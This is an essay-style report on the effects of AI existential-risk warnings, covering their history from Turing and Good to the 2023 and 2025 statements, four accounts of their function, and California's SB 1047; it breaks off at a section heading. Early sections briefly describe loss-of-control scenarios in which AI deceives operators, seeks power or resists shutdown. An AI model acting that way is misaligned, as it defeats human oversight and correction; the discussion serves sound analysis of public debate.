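# What Existential-Risk Warnings Do in Public and Expert Discussion of AI

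## The warnings and the question of what they do

Existential-risk warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) are public statements that AI could wipe out humanity or permanently escape human control. For decades, a few mathematicians and philosophers made such warnings and got little attention. In 2023, leading computer scientists and the heads of large AI companies joined them, and people have argued ever since about what the warnings accomplish. Defenders think they alert governments to a danger while there is still time to act. Some critics think they draw attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions, fraud and lost jobs. Others suspect that the warnings serve as advertising, because they imply that AI products are powerful. These are all claims about the warnings' effects, and someone could accept or reject any of them without first deciding whether AI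 endangers humanity.

### The danger and its vocabulary

The standard definition of an existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Existential Risks*, he defined it as a risk whose outcome would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail" its potential. He excluded a conventional world war, and even a Nazi-style regime that lasted a decade, because humanity could eventually recover from them. In the AI debate, people usually narrow the definition to the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The change matters because a machine civilisation that outlived humanity might itself count as intelligent life originating on Earth.

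Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition. *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, an article from the Washington think tank Brookings, describes generally intelligent systems as those that match or surpass human intelligence. Superintelligence means AI that far outperforms every human at nearly every intellectual task. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, lists several ways this could happen. A system might pursue a badly specified objective, drift from its original goals, seek power, deceive its operators or resist being switched off.

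Loss of control and existential risk overlap but are not the same. If engineers lost control of an AI system for a week and then regained it, that would not be an existential catastrophe, however much harm it caused. A permanent loss of control could be one even if nobody died. And an obedient AI might help someone who wanted to kill everyone do so.

The argument for the danger starts from the observation that humans dominate other animals through intelligence rather than strength. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, argued that just as the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas, the fate of humans would depend more on a machine with greater general intelligence than on humans themselves. Such a machine might arrive quickly, because a system better than any engineer at designing machines could build a better successor, which could do the same again. *Should We Fear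 Supersmart Robots?*, in Scientific American, describes the danger as a machine that becomes extremely good at achieving something other than what people wanted. The machine would not have to hate people to harm them. The Singularity Institute, an early research group on the subject, stressed that people need scarce resources to live and that an indifferent machine could compete for them. Almost any goal would also give a system a reason to avoid shutdown, since it achieves nothing once it is off. If developers cannot reliably give a system the aims they intend, and rivalry pushes them to build it anyway, they may get no chance to correct the mistake.

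Critics contest every step in that argument, from runaway self-improvement to the idea that a capable system would pursue goals of its own. Their dispute with its supporters is about machines, so finding out how the argument affects the people who hear it requires separate evidence about those people.

### Sixty years of statements

Alan Turing expected as early as 1951 that machines would at some stage "take control" (Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). The mathematician Irving John Good wrote the passage that later writers quote most. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that surpasses all human intellectual activity, and reasoned that such a machine could design better machines, which would set off an "intelligence explosion".

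Good was the paper's only signatory, and he wanted speed rather than a pause. He opened with the claim that the survival of man "depends on the early construction" of such a machine. His condition, which Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* reprints, was that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". By 1998 he had changed his mind. In a review, *The human era is ending*, the philosopher John Gray (2023) quotes an autobiographical note in which Good, writing of himself in the third person, suspected that "survival" should read "extinction". Good now thought international competition would prevent anyone from stopping the machines.

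Bostrom's July 2014 book brought the idea to general readers. He too had no signatories, and he asked for preparation. Humans "get to make the first move", he wrote, so the task is to work out in advance how to make an intelligence explosion survivable. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) described the book as a dense but best-selling meditation, and summed up its thesis as a warning of a danger greater than nuclear weapons.

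The first mass petition came from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit founded in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks. Its *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March, about a week after OpenAI released its model GPT-4. The institute called on all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, publicly and verifiably, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Developers and outside experts would use the pause to write shared safety rules. The institute also wanted new regulators, independent audits, watermarks on AI output and legal liability for harm caused by AI. Its concerns included propaganda and the automation of jobs as well as loss of control. The signatories included the entrepreneur Elon Musk, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the Apple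 co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. The institute's website shows 31,810 signatures.

Two months later, on 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence ranking extinction risk from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. It did not call for a pause, a law or an agency. According to the page that hosts it, the statement was meant to "open up discussion" of the most severe risks and to make it common knowledge that many experts took them seriously. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) put Bengio and his fellow Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton at the head of the list of signatories, together with the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, then the best-known developers of advanced AI. It noted that Meta's leaders had not signed. The statement's brevity probably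 helped to gather such a mixed group, since signing committed no one to a policy.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute again asked for a specific measure. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) counted more than 700 signatories on 22 October, the day of the launch. The number had passed 50,000 by the time the Center for AI Safety covered the statement in its *AI Safety Newsletter #65*. The institute's launch announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), is now dated the following March on its website. Hardin's list of signatories includes Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry, the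 right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, evangelical leaders and an adviser to the Pope. It includes none of the three company heads who had signed the May 2023 statement. The 2025 statement described superintelligence as the declared goal of many leading AI companies, so any of those three who signed it would have been opposing his own company's plans.

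### Four questions about one warning

On the day of the extinction statement, the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) asked in its headline whether the statement was a marketing ploy. Readers could take that as a question about whether the warning was true, whether the signers believed it, what they intended by it or what effect it would have. It helps to consider these questions separately.

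Suppose a woman who sells fire alarms sets one off in a crowded office. There may or may not be a fire, and she may believe there is one and be wrong. She may want everybody to leave, or to demonstrate her product, or both. People may get out safely or be hurt on the stairs, and the landlord may order forty alarms the next morning. Nearly any combination of these is possible. We can't conclude from the landlord's order that the building was safe, or from a real fire that she wasn't thinking of the sale. She might even set off the alarm only to make a sale, unaware of a real fire in the basement, and save everyone in the building.

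The answers still bear on one another a little. Her commercial interest is a decent reason to check for smoke before running, and if she is also a trained fire inspector, her belief is some evidence of fire. But checking still means looking for smoke, because her order book can't show whether there is a fire.

Some writers on AI infer the effects of existential-risk warnings from whether the warnings are true. El Louadi's (2025) preprint *Humanity in the Age of AI* argues that nobody has observed an intelligence explosion or an intractably misaligned system, then concludes that the existential-risk thesis "functions primarily as an ideological distraction" from the concentration of economic and computing power. Even if the technical case were sound, this conclusion would not follow, because a false warning can leave attention to other problems unchanged or even increase it. The preprint names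 three consequences: misdirected money and policy effort, rules that favour dominant firms, and a public that accepts present harms as the price of avoiding an apocalypse. Each needs its own evidence from budgets, laws or audiences, which arguments about the limits of machine learning cannot supply. The opposite mistake is to infer that warning of a danger cannot have bad side effects because the danger is real.

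The American sociologist Robert K. Merton developed terms for this problem in *Manifest and Latent Functions* (1957). He complained that sociologists kept confusing people's conscious motives with the objective consequences of their actions, although motive and function "vary independently". He therefore distinguished manifest from latent functions. Both are consequences that help a group or society to adjust, but participants intend and recognise the manifest ones and neither intend nor recognise the latent ones. Using the Hopi rain ceremony as his example, Merton objected that calling it a superstition explains nothing about its role in the life of the group. The ceremony may strengthen ties among its participants even if it produces no rain.

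"Hype" and "doomerism" can both be used for name-calling. The laboratories did not stop for six months in 2023, so the pause letter failed to achieve what it requested. It is still an open question whether the letter changed what newspapers printed, whom ministers invited or how much influence ordinary people thought they had.

Merton's scheme needs two adjustments before it fits warnings about AI. First, he reserved "function" for helpful consequences and called damaging ones dysfunctions, but the parties here disagree about what counts as damage. In this report, a function is any effect that a way of speaking has on its audience or on institutions, whether or not the speaker intends it. Likewise, "existential-risk rhetoric" means warnings of extinction or loss of control, studied for their effects on an audience, and does not imply insincerity. Second, Merton's distinction between manifest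 and latent functions has no obvious place for an aim that a speaker conceals. If company heads gained influence over regulation through the 2023 statement without seeking it, that was a latent function. If they sought it and kept quiet, the effect was intended but undeclared. People who call the warnings a ploy are alleging concealment, and to prove it they would need evidence of intention, such as internal memos or testimony. The claim that the warnings strengthened those companies could be true whatever the companies intended.

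### What different evidence can show

Close reading of texts is the most common method and requires the fewest resources. It can establish who acts in a warning, who suffers, what the writer leaves out and which remedies the wording makes seem natural. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) used it to study scholarly papers on AI and existential risk. They searched two large databases, screened 188 abstracts and selected 81 peer-reviewed papers in English, and at least two of them read each paper. They reported that human-like depictions of AI were widespread, while discussion of infrastructure, politics and the power of large technology firms was scarce. This is good evidence of a gap in those papers, but it doesn't show whether reading them makes people think less about large technology firms. The search also deliberately excluded blogs, books and speeches, where much of the public argument takes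 place.

Press coverage also changes warnings before they reach the public. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) used the word "ban" in its headline, but the computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of the signatories, said in the launch announcement that this was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025) described the statement as concerning AGI, a much lower bar than superintelligence. Many people will have seen only the headlines.

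Experiments measure effects more directly. A researcher randomly assigns participants to read a warning, a different text or nothing, and then asks everyone the same questions. Because the assignment is random, the researcher can attribute a difference between the groups' average answers to the text, within the limits of sampling error. But participants typically read one short passage and answer within minutes, so researchers learn little about the effect of years of headlines, or about whether anyone later votes or protests differently. A null result is also ambiguous, since people who have already heard the warning many times may have little left to learn from it.

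Surveys record what people think, and interviews also record how they explain it, but neither method often shows where the opinion came from. The Center for AI Safety's press release for its statement cited a poll in which 61 percent of Americans believed that AI threatens humanity's future. That poll came before the statement, so the statement cannot have caused the result. The arithmetic in campaigners' polls also needs checking. The Future of Life Institute found in 2025 that 5 percent of Americans supported the status quo of unregulated development. Its president, Max Tegmark, announced that 95 percent do not want "a race to superintelligence". He seems to have subtracted 5 from 100, which would count everyone who gave another answer, including any who were unsure, as an opponent of the race.

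The public record of speeches, laws, budgets and company decisions shows what followed a warning. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the Center for AI Safety's phrase about the risk of extinction in a speech to the European Parliament, as Bareis and colleagues point out. The wording is so close that there is little doubt the sentence reached her. It is much harder to say what the Commission would have done without it, because its work on AI legislation began well before 2023. Conclusions drawn from the record also depend on the period it covers. According to Brookings, policymakers had moved away from existential risk by the Paris summit on AI in 2025, so anyone who took the speech as proof of lasting influence would have had to revise that view within two years.

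## Four accounts of their function: informing, distracting, selling and gaining influence

When Ursula von der Leyen repeated the Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction in a 2023 speech, a defender of the warnings could say that experts had told a politician about a danger and she had listened. Kayser-Bril (2026) is more critical in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that monitors automated decision-making. He notes that seconds later she praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States, and that she later pushed to weaken much of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. In his view, the warnings drew politicians away from harms they had already been discussing, such as discrimination and deepfakes. Other critics focus more on how the warnings help the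 companies raise money or help their chiefs gain standing with governments.

According to the four accounts, existential-risk warnings inform, they distract, they sell, or they win influence for the people who build AI. Each account rests on its own premises and predicts something researchers could look for.

### Informing

On this account the speakers believe in the danger and tell the people who can do something about it.

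1. People who know the technology well believe that AI could cause an existential catastrophe.
2. Officials and the public know less about this danger than they do.
3. A loss on that scale deserves attention even if it is unlikely.
4. Warnings pass the experts' judgement on to people who can act.
5. Therefore warnings inform the people who hear them.

The Center for AI Safety takes this view of its own statement, which it published partly to make the experts' concern widely known. The statement can inform people even if the danger isn't real. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, count more than 100 professors of AI among the signatories, and anyone who didn't know that so many were worried learned it from the statement.

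The philosopher Huw Price gives the best defence of the claim that an unlikely catastrophe deserves attention. *Big bang, low bar* (Price 2024) argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Price was answering a June 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature*, which had told readers to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks, and had dismissed talk of existential risk as fearmongering.

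Under this principle, if investigating a possible disaster gives a good chance of preventing it, doing so is worthwhile roughly when p × L is greater than C, where p is the disaster's probability, L is the loss it would cause and C is the value of the resources needed to investigate it. The probability below which we may stop investigating is therefore about C divided by L, which shrinks as the loss grows. Price takes a benchmark from commercial aviation, where about 100,000 flights a day and roughly three serious accidents a year give a rate of about one in 10 million flights. He treats that as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that could cause human extinction. A one-in-10-million chance of losing eight billion people is an expected loss of 800 lives, so the limit isn't excessive. But the aviation figure is a rate per flight, and he doesn't say what corresponds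 to a flight in AI. It could be a year, a new model or the whole future of the technology, and the limit would be far stricter on some of these readings than on others.

Price's cautionary example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The day before, engineers at the company that supplied the seals for its booster rockets had argued for hours that it was too cold to launch. NASA officials objected to the advice, and the company's managers overruled their own engineers. NASA's management told the later inquiry that it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000. NASA engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put the risk at about 1 in 100.

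The comparison is a little generous to the AI researchers, as Price half admits. The engineers had designed the part that failed, whereas nobody has built AGI, and leading researchers disagree about whether it would be dangerous. Price answers that someone who says we can forget about extinction needs to be nearly certain, while someone who says we should keep an eye on it does not. Similarly, an emergency room accepts many false alarms because sending home one person with a heart attack is so much worse.

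That works as long as false alarms use up few resources. An emergency room that admitted everyone with a sore chest would run out of beds. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, compare the reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that we should believe in God because damnation would be infinitely bad. An infinite loss outweighs everything else at any probability above zero. They point out that we don't live this way, since humanity spends relatively little on preventing an asteroid strike. Their objection applies to anyone who counts extinction as an infinite loss, but Price's principle also works with finite losses. Price also replies that the probabilities experts claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. The asteroid example rather supports him, because astronomers do search for asteroids, which costs little, although nobody has built a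 shield. The two sides are closer than they sound, since Richards and colleagues want some research on extinction to continue but object to calling it a global priority. They disagree with Price about how probable the disaster is, which a principle about attention can't settle.

Other critics doubt that the speakers believe their own warnings. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) came out the day after the extinction statement. It argues that if the signatories think existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments, and that since they didn't, they don't think so. But the statement gave no date, so an executive who feared a system ten years away could sign it and go on working. An executive might also think that stopping alone would just leave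 the field to less careful rivals. O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, calls this "paranoid logic" that rules out any real pause. The argument is convenient because it permits a company to do what it wanted to do anyway, so the companies' conduct is weak evidence of what their leaders believe.

People who give something up to speak are more credible. Geoffrey Hinton said he left Google in 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. Many of the academic signatories had no AI company to promote.

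Warnings can pass on little of the experts' judgement, which weakens the informing account. The extinction statement, for example, contained no probability, no date and no description of how the disaster would happen. A reader could learn from it that eminent people were worried but almost nothing about why. If the informing account is right, people who hear a warning should be able to describe the danger better than before, and those who had heard least about it should improve most. Experts with nothing to sell should also give much the same advice as those who run companies, and officials should respond with measures that specifically address loss of control or extinction, such as tests for dangerous abilities or ways of shutting a system down.

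### Distracting

The distraction hypothesis holds that existential-risk warnings draw attention or resources away from present harms. Those who say the warnings distract from what AI companies are doing include some of those companies' own employees, as well as academics and other researchers. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), both professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, objected in May 2023 to what they saw as science fiction posing as science, and asked for attention to today's problems. UW Medicine's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* reports a similar complaint by academic ethicists. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru calls the warnings a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies. Nick Clegg, who was president of global affairs at Meta, also wanted full attention on current problems, and a co-author of Richards and colleagues is a vice-president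 at Google.

Philosophers had mostly left the argument to newspapers and blogs until Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out its premises in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. Their version, condensed, is:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has these effects: (a) more hype and investment; (b) technology executives dominate discussions of AI policy while arguing for self-regulation; (c) AI companies frame public debate around future risks; (d) political leaders aim legislation at future systems.
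2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.
3. Therefore it distracts from those harms.

They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported. Six of the seven authors list only universities, a business school or a military academy as affiliations. The seventh, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, and the paper discloses his affiliation. An employee of an organisation that issues warnings has an interest in showing that warnings do no harm. This is a reason to check the reply as carefully as the authors check the argument, though it doesn't make the paper wrong.

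The reply's strongest argument is about investment. Funding for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, grew almost eightfold from its 2022 level to reach $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues say there is no evidence that warnings caused this, and propose that ChatGPT both attracted the investors and alarmed the public. That is very likely the main explanation, but the warnings could still have made a smaller contribution, and the paper offers no comparison that would detect one.

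It argues that rich industries have always dominated policy discussions, and that tobacco and energy executives did so while playing down risks. That explains why ministers invite chief executives, but not why these chief executives talk about extinction. Kayser-Bril draws the opposite conclusion from the same history. In December 1953 the heads of several cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to ask for more research instead of disputing the findings about smoking. Other industries copied them. Even nuclear companies, he says, always minimised the chance or the scale of an accident. So if AI executives advertise catastrophe, their motives need a new explanation. He concedes that a secret plan is unlikely and supposes that they noticed a useful story and adopted it.

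Swoboda and colleagues argue that companies don't frame debate around the future, but the two episodes they cite from 2024 are weak evidence. In the first, Google's chief executive called biased and historically inaccurate output from the company's image generator unacceptable and took the feature offline. Google was responding to an embarrassment already in the news, which doesn't show what topics it raises when it has a choice. In the second, whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI used restrictive agreements to keep employees from telling regulators about safety risks. But a company that silenced its employees could still warn the public through its chief executive, and might prefer to be the only one doing so.

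The paper points out that California's governor signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes in 2024, and that President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job displacement. O'Sullivan agrees about the order's contents but observes that its strongest obligations fell on future systems trained with more than a set amount of computing power. He reads the order as mentioning present harms while directing its enforcement at hypothetical ones. Counting the topics covered supports the paper's view, but O'Sullivan is comparing the strength of the duties imposed.

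Swoboda and colleagues reply that attention isn't always zero-sum, so these effects "do not necessarily lead to distraction". A critic needs only to show that they usually do. The paper also relies on a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, who found that Google searches about AI ethics had grown or held steady and that donors had kept funding organisations in the field. This is the weakest part of the reply, because interest in almost everything to do with AI was likely to rise after ChatGPT, and the warnings could still have slowed the growth of interest in AI ethics. For example, a newspaper might run 100 stories on AI in one year, 50 of them about present harms, and 200 the next year, 70 of them about present harms. Coverage of present harms would have grown, but its share would have fallen from 50 to 35 percent. If the newspaper would have run 160 stories without the warnings, 80 of them about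 present harms, then the warnings reduced that coverage by ten stories.

The paper's version also leaves out the simplest mechanism, which Richards and colleagues describe. Governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so much, and people copy one another's choice of what to worry about. If extinction becomes a global priority, something else moves down the list, even if nobody profits or schemes. For warnings to distract from present harms, though, the time spent on them must come from those harms rather than from unrelated topics. Richards and colleagues also grant that talk of rogue superintelligence can draw the public towards AI safety in general.

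Their most concrete example is a direct conflict between the two agendas that doesn't depend on limited attention. Rules against the open release of AI models make sense if the aim is to stop a system from escaping control, but the same rules may make it harder to inspect models or prevent monopolies. The agendas agree elsewhere, and Brauner and Chan argue that work on present harms could help prevent the worst outcomes.

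If the distraction hypothesis is right, people who read a warning should care less about present harms than people who read something else. Experimenters can test this by randomly assigning what people read. Newspapers, legislatures and funders should also give present harms less attention or money than they would have without the warnings. This is much harder to test, because nobody can observe what they would have done without the warnings.

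The distraction argument, as Swoboda and colleagues set it out, combines three claims. Besides the claim that warnings distract, it includes one about investment, which belongs to the selling account, and one about executives, which belongs to the influence account. Critics could therefore be wrong about distraction and still be right about the other two.

### Selling

Some companies claim their systems can recognise emotions from people's faces, although the scientific evidence for this is poor. Senator Jeff Merkley, an Oregon Democrat, feared that governments would use such systems to pick out dissidents in a crowd with great accuracy. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on AI products that don't work as promised, uses his fear as an example of criti-hype. Banning emotion recognition only at protests would leave people unprotected in job interviews and criminal investigations, where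 the system's errors matter. It would also lend support to the manufacturers' claim that the product works.

Lee Vinsel, an American scholar of technology, introduced the term in 2021 for criticism that depends on the hype around its target and adds to it. The paper pairs the term with an older contrast between "wishful worries" about a mythical version of a technology and the "actual agonies" of the real one. Vinsel was mainly criticizing other critics. In 2024, according to the National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is*, he still complained that academics who denounce technology's harms prefer to study fashionable inventions that hardly anyone uses yet.

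The term "criti-hype" needs care when applied to extinction warnings. It fits a campaigner who takes a laboratory's forecast at face value, but it fits a chief executive less well, since he is the one making the forecast. Using it also assumes that claims about the technology's power are inflated. There is separate evidence of this for emotion recognition, but the power of future superintelligent systems is still in dispute, so calling a warning about them criti-hype takes a side on whether the warning is true. The claim that warnings help sell AI does not depend on that assumption.

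1. A warning that AI could end humanity implies that AI is, or will soon be, extraordinarily powerful.
2. Investors, customers and job applicants are drawn to powerful technology.
3. Therefore warnings increase the money and talent that flow to the companies that build AI.

The Nature editorial made this argument about investment, and Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, extend it to publicity and recruitment. They add that media companies also profit, because alarming stories attract readers and pessimists seem cleverer than optimists. O'Sullivan thinks the story of superintelligence explains why Microsoft would invest $13 billion in OpenAI, since ordinary business measures seem irrelevant to a firm building humanity's last invention. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) argues that articles, keynote talks and social media posts jointly create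 hype, and with it the urgency they appear to report. If so, a warning could help sell AI without looking like an advertisement.

A warning that AI could escape control may suggest that it is powerful, but it also suggests that it is a bad product, because a system that has escaped control no longer obeys its owner. Such warnings therefore help sell AI only to people who give more weight to its power than to its unreliability. Investors betting on the distant future might do so, but a hospital choosing software for next month probably wouldn't.

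Another objection is that the warnings invite regulation and delay. Swoboda and colleagues call it a risky strategy for a company to frighten the public and policymakers, who may then demand more rules immediately. The pause letter asked for a moratorium and legal liability, which shareholders would not welcome. This is a good argument against the idea that companies planned the warnings as advertising, but a weaker one against the idea that warnings sell, because an investor can act this month while a legislature may take years and then do nothing. How much a speaker risks also depends on the text. The three company heads who signed the extinction statement, which committed them to nothing, did not sign the 2025 call for a prohibition. Someone using warnings to sell would make this choice, but so would someone who feared extinction and thought a prohibition was the wrong remedy.

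*AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) tries to rebut critics who accused Elon Musk of warning about AI to increase sales. It points out that he had given $10 million to keep AI beneficial two years before anyone made the accusation. The gift is some evidence that he was sincere, but it has no bearing on how his warnings affected the market, because sincere warnings can also increase sales. Bristow and colleagues go further, saying that well-meaning academics may unintentionally promote the companies' interests.

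If warnings sell, companies whose leaders issue them should raise money on better terms than similar companies whose leaders don't. Meta's leaders did not sign the extinction statement, but Meta is a poor comparison because it can fund AI from its advertising business. People who read a warning should also rate AI products as more capable, and be more willing to pay for them, than people who read a plain description.

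### Gaining influence

Regulatory capture occurs when firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. One argument applies this idea to AI.

1. Warnings persuade governments that AI is so dangerous that they must act.
2. Governments know less about AI than the companies do, so they turn to the companies for advice.
3. The companies use that access to obtain rules that suit them.
4. Therefore warnings increase the companies' power over their own regulation.

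O'Sullivan writes that the makers of AI have positioned themselves as humanity's "reluctant guardians", indispensable because they alone understand the threat. Bristow and colleagues collect several versions of this argument from other critics. In one, executives tell regulators to be terrified and then offer themselves as the only people who can help.

Each step has some support. Governments took up the language of extinction in 2023, although many had moved on by 2025. They also consulted chief executives, although Swoboda and colleagues fairly reply that academics, politicians and campaigners signed the same statement. The problem is that critics mean two different things by rules that suit the companies. In the moat version, the companies want heavy rules because a large firm can afford lawyers and auditors and a newcomer can't. In the deflection version, they want to look as if they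 favour regulation while avoiding any rule that would bind them. A company can't easily pursue both aims with the same bill.

One test came in 2024 with California's Senate Bill 1047, by the state senator Scott Wiener. The bill would have required developers of large AI models, and the firms that sold them computing power for training, to put safeguards in place against catastrophic harm, and would have created a state Board of Frontier Models to oversee them. Companies would have needed the ability to switch off models under their direct control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Their other main duties, according to Digital Insurance's *OpenAI says California's controversial AI bill will hurt innovation*, would have been to take reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe and to submit a statement of compliance to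 the state's attorney general. Companies that failed could have faced lawsuits and civil penalties. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of the organisation that had published the extinction statement, was among the bill's backers.

OpenAI's chief executive had signed that statement. On 21 August 2024 OpenAI (2024) sent Wiener a letter opposing the bill. The company said it supported federal regulation, and Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, argued that the bill could slow progress and drive companies out of California. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported Wiener's reply that the letter did not criticise a single provision of the bill. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) asked the governor for a veto the next day, arguing that the bill was premature and would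 duplicate federal work. Startups and venture capitalists also opposed it. Anthropic, whose chief executive had also signed the extinction statement, told the governor that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He feared it would give the public a false sense of security and curtail innovation. He also said he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known risks from AI in the previous 30 days.

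A warning organisation helped to bring about a bill that, on the moat version, OpenAI should have welcomed as a barrier to rivals, but OpenAI fought it. The test has limits, because the bill's duties fell on developers of the largest models, so it was never an ideal moat. The startups and investors who opposed it evidently still feared its effects on them. The episode does show that talk of extinction does not reliably lead to the rules that large companies want.

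The evidence fits the deflection version better. OpenAI supported regulation in general, and federal regulation in particular, but opposed the binding state bill that was about to reach the governor's desk, when Congress had no equivalent law ready. Still, one letter isn't enough to distinguish deflection from an honest preference for a single national rulebook, which many businesses across industries share. And if supporting a bill and opposing it both count as capture, the account predicts nothing. To be testable, it has to predict that companies that warn of catastrophe will keep endorsing regulation while opposing each enforceable rule. OpenAI's conduct in 2024 is one example of this pattern, and Anthropic's is a partial exception.

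It is also doubtful that the warnings helped OpenAI get its way. Ordinary lobbying by a large local industry would explain the veto, and Newsom opened his message by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. If anything, the extinction statement had strengthened the other side.

The case is also relevant to the distraction account. In one session, California's lawmakers passed bills on present harms and a bill on catastrophe. The governor signed more than a dozen of the bills on present harms and vetoed the one on catastrophe. Concern about catastrophe therefore did not crowd out everything else in Sacramento that year, though the bills on present harms might have been stronger if catastrophe had received less attention.

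### Where the accounts meet

| Account | Held by | What we should observe if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informing | Price, on why the danger merits attention; the Center for AI Safety | Listeners understand the danger better; experts with and without a commercial stake give similar advice; officials adopt measures aimed at it | Listeners become more frightened without learning anything; advice follows the speaker's interests |
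| Distracting | Mittelstadt and Wachter; Richards and colleagues; Kayser-Bril | Readers of warnings care less about present harms; present harms get less coverage, law and money than they otherwise would | Concern about both rises together, and new money for one does not come out of the other |
| Selling | Bristow and colleagues; O’Sullivan | Readers think AI products more capable; companies that warn attract money and staff more easily than similar companies that don't | Investors and customers treat warnings as a sign of a faulty product or of costly rules to come |
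| Gaining influence | O’Sullivan; critics whom Bristow and colleagues cite | Officials consult companies more after warnings, and the resulting rules hinder rivals or bind nobody | Warnings lead to enforceable rules that the companies oppose and fail to stop |

The four accounts in the table are mostly compatible, and a single warning can fit all of them. Suppose a retired professor who owns no shares tells a minister that AI could escape human control, which she had never considered. She cancels a meeting about an algorithm that wrongly cuts people's benefits and invites three chief executives to explain the danger. An investor reads about the invitation and buys shares in one of their companies. The professor meant only to inform the minister, but his warning also distracted her from the algorithm, helped sell shares and gave the executives influence.

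Some combinations of these functions do conflict. A warning that leads to a law the companies hate may have informed lawmakers well but reduced the companies' influence. Strict rules can also cancel a gain in investment, so selling and informing may work together in the month of a warning but conflict two years later. The moat and deflection versions of capture conflict over any one bill.

The accounts can also be true of different listeners. The warnings could strongly affect an investor, a minister and a campaigner against biased software, yet show no average effect across the whole public. Bristow and colleagues report that some critics would be content if people who warn of extinction acknowledged that the talk benefits technology companies, whether or not the concern is valid. A person could acknowledge this and still fully believe the warnings.

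## Close readings of the warnings: who acts and who has control

Each of the four accounts predicts how people will respond to a warning, but none deals much with its wording, which may affect whom readers hold responsible for a danger and whether they think anyone can do something about it. Critical discourse analysis is the study of how wording and argument in texts reflect and support power relations. A "discourse" is a settled way of talking about a subject. For example, managers who talk about "headcount" may find it easier to cut jobs than managers who talk about employees by name.

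Suppose a railway company puts up a sign that reads "Delays are possible owing to staff shortages". An analyst would ask who acts in the sentence, who suffers, who is missing and what the writer takes for granted. Nobody acts in this one, and the shortages seem to happen on their own. She would then compare it with an equally true sentence, such as "We hired too few drivers, so your train will be late". The comparison shows what the company left out. It doesn't prove that the company wanted to hide it, because whoever made the sign may have copied an old one. It also doesn't prove that the sign fooled anybody, since most passengers probably blame the company anyway.

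Analysts also look for presuppositions, the things a sentence takes for granted. The usual test is to negate the sentence and see what it still takes for granted. "Anna has stopped smoking" and "Anna hasn't stopped smoking" both take for granted that Anna used to smoke. Someone who thinks she never did can't correct either sentence by adding or removing a "not". They have to object to the assumption itself, which takes more effort and can make them look pedantic.

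### The extinction statement

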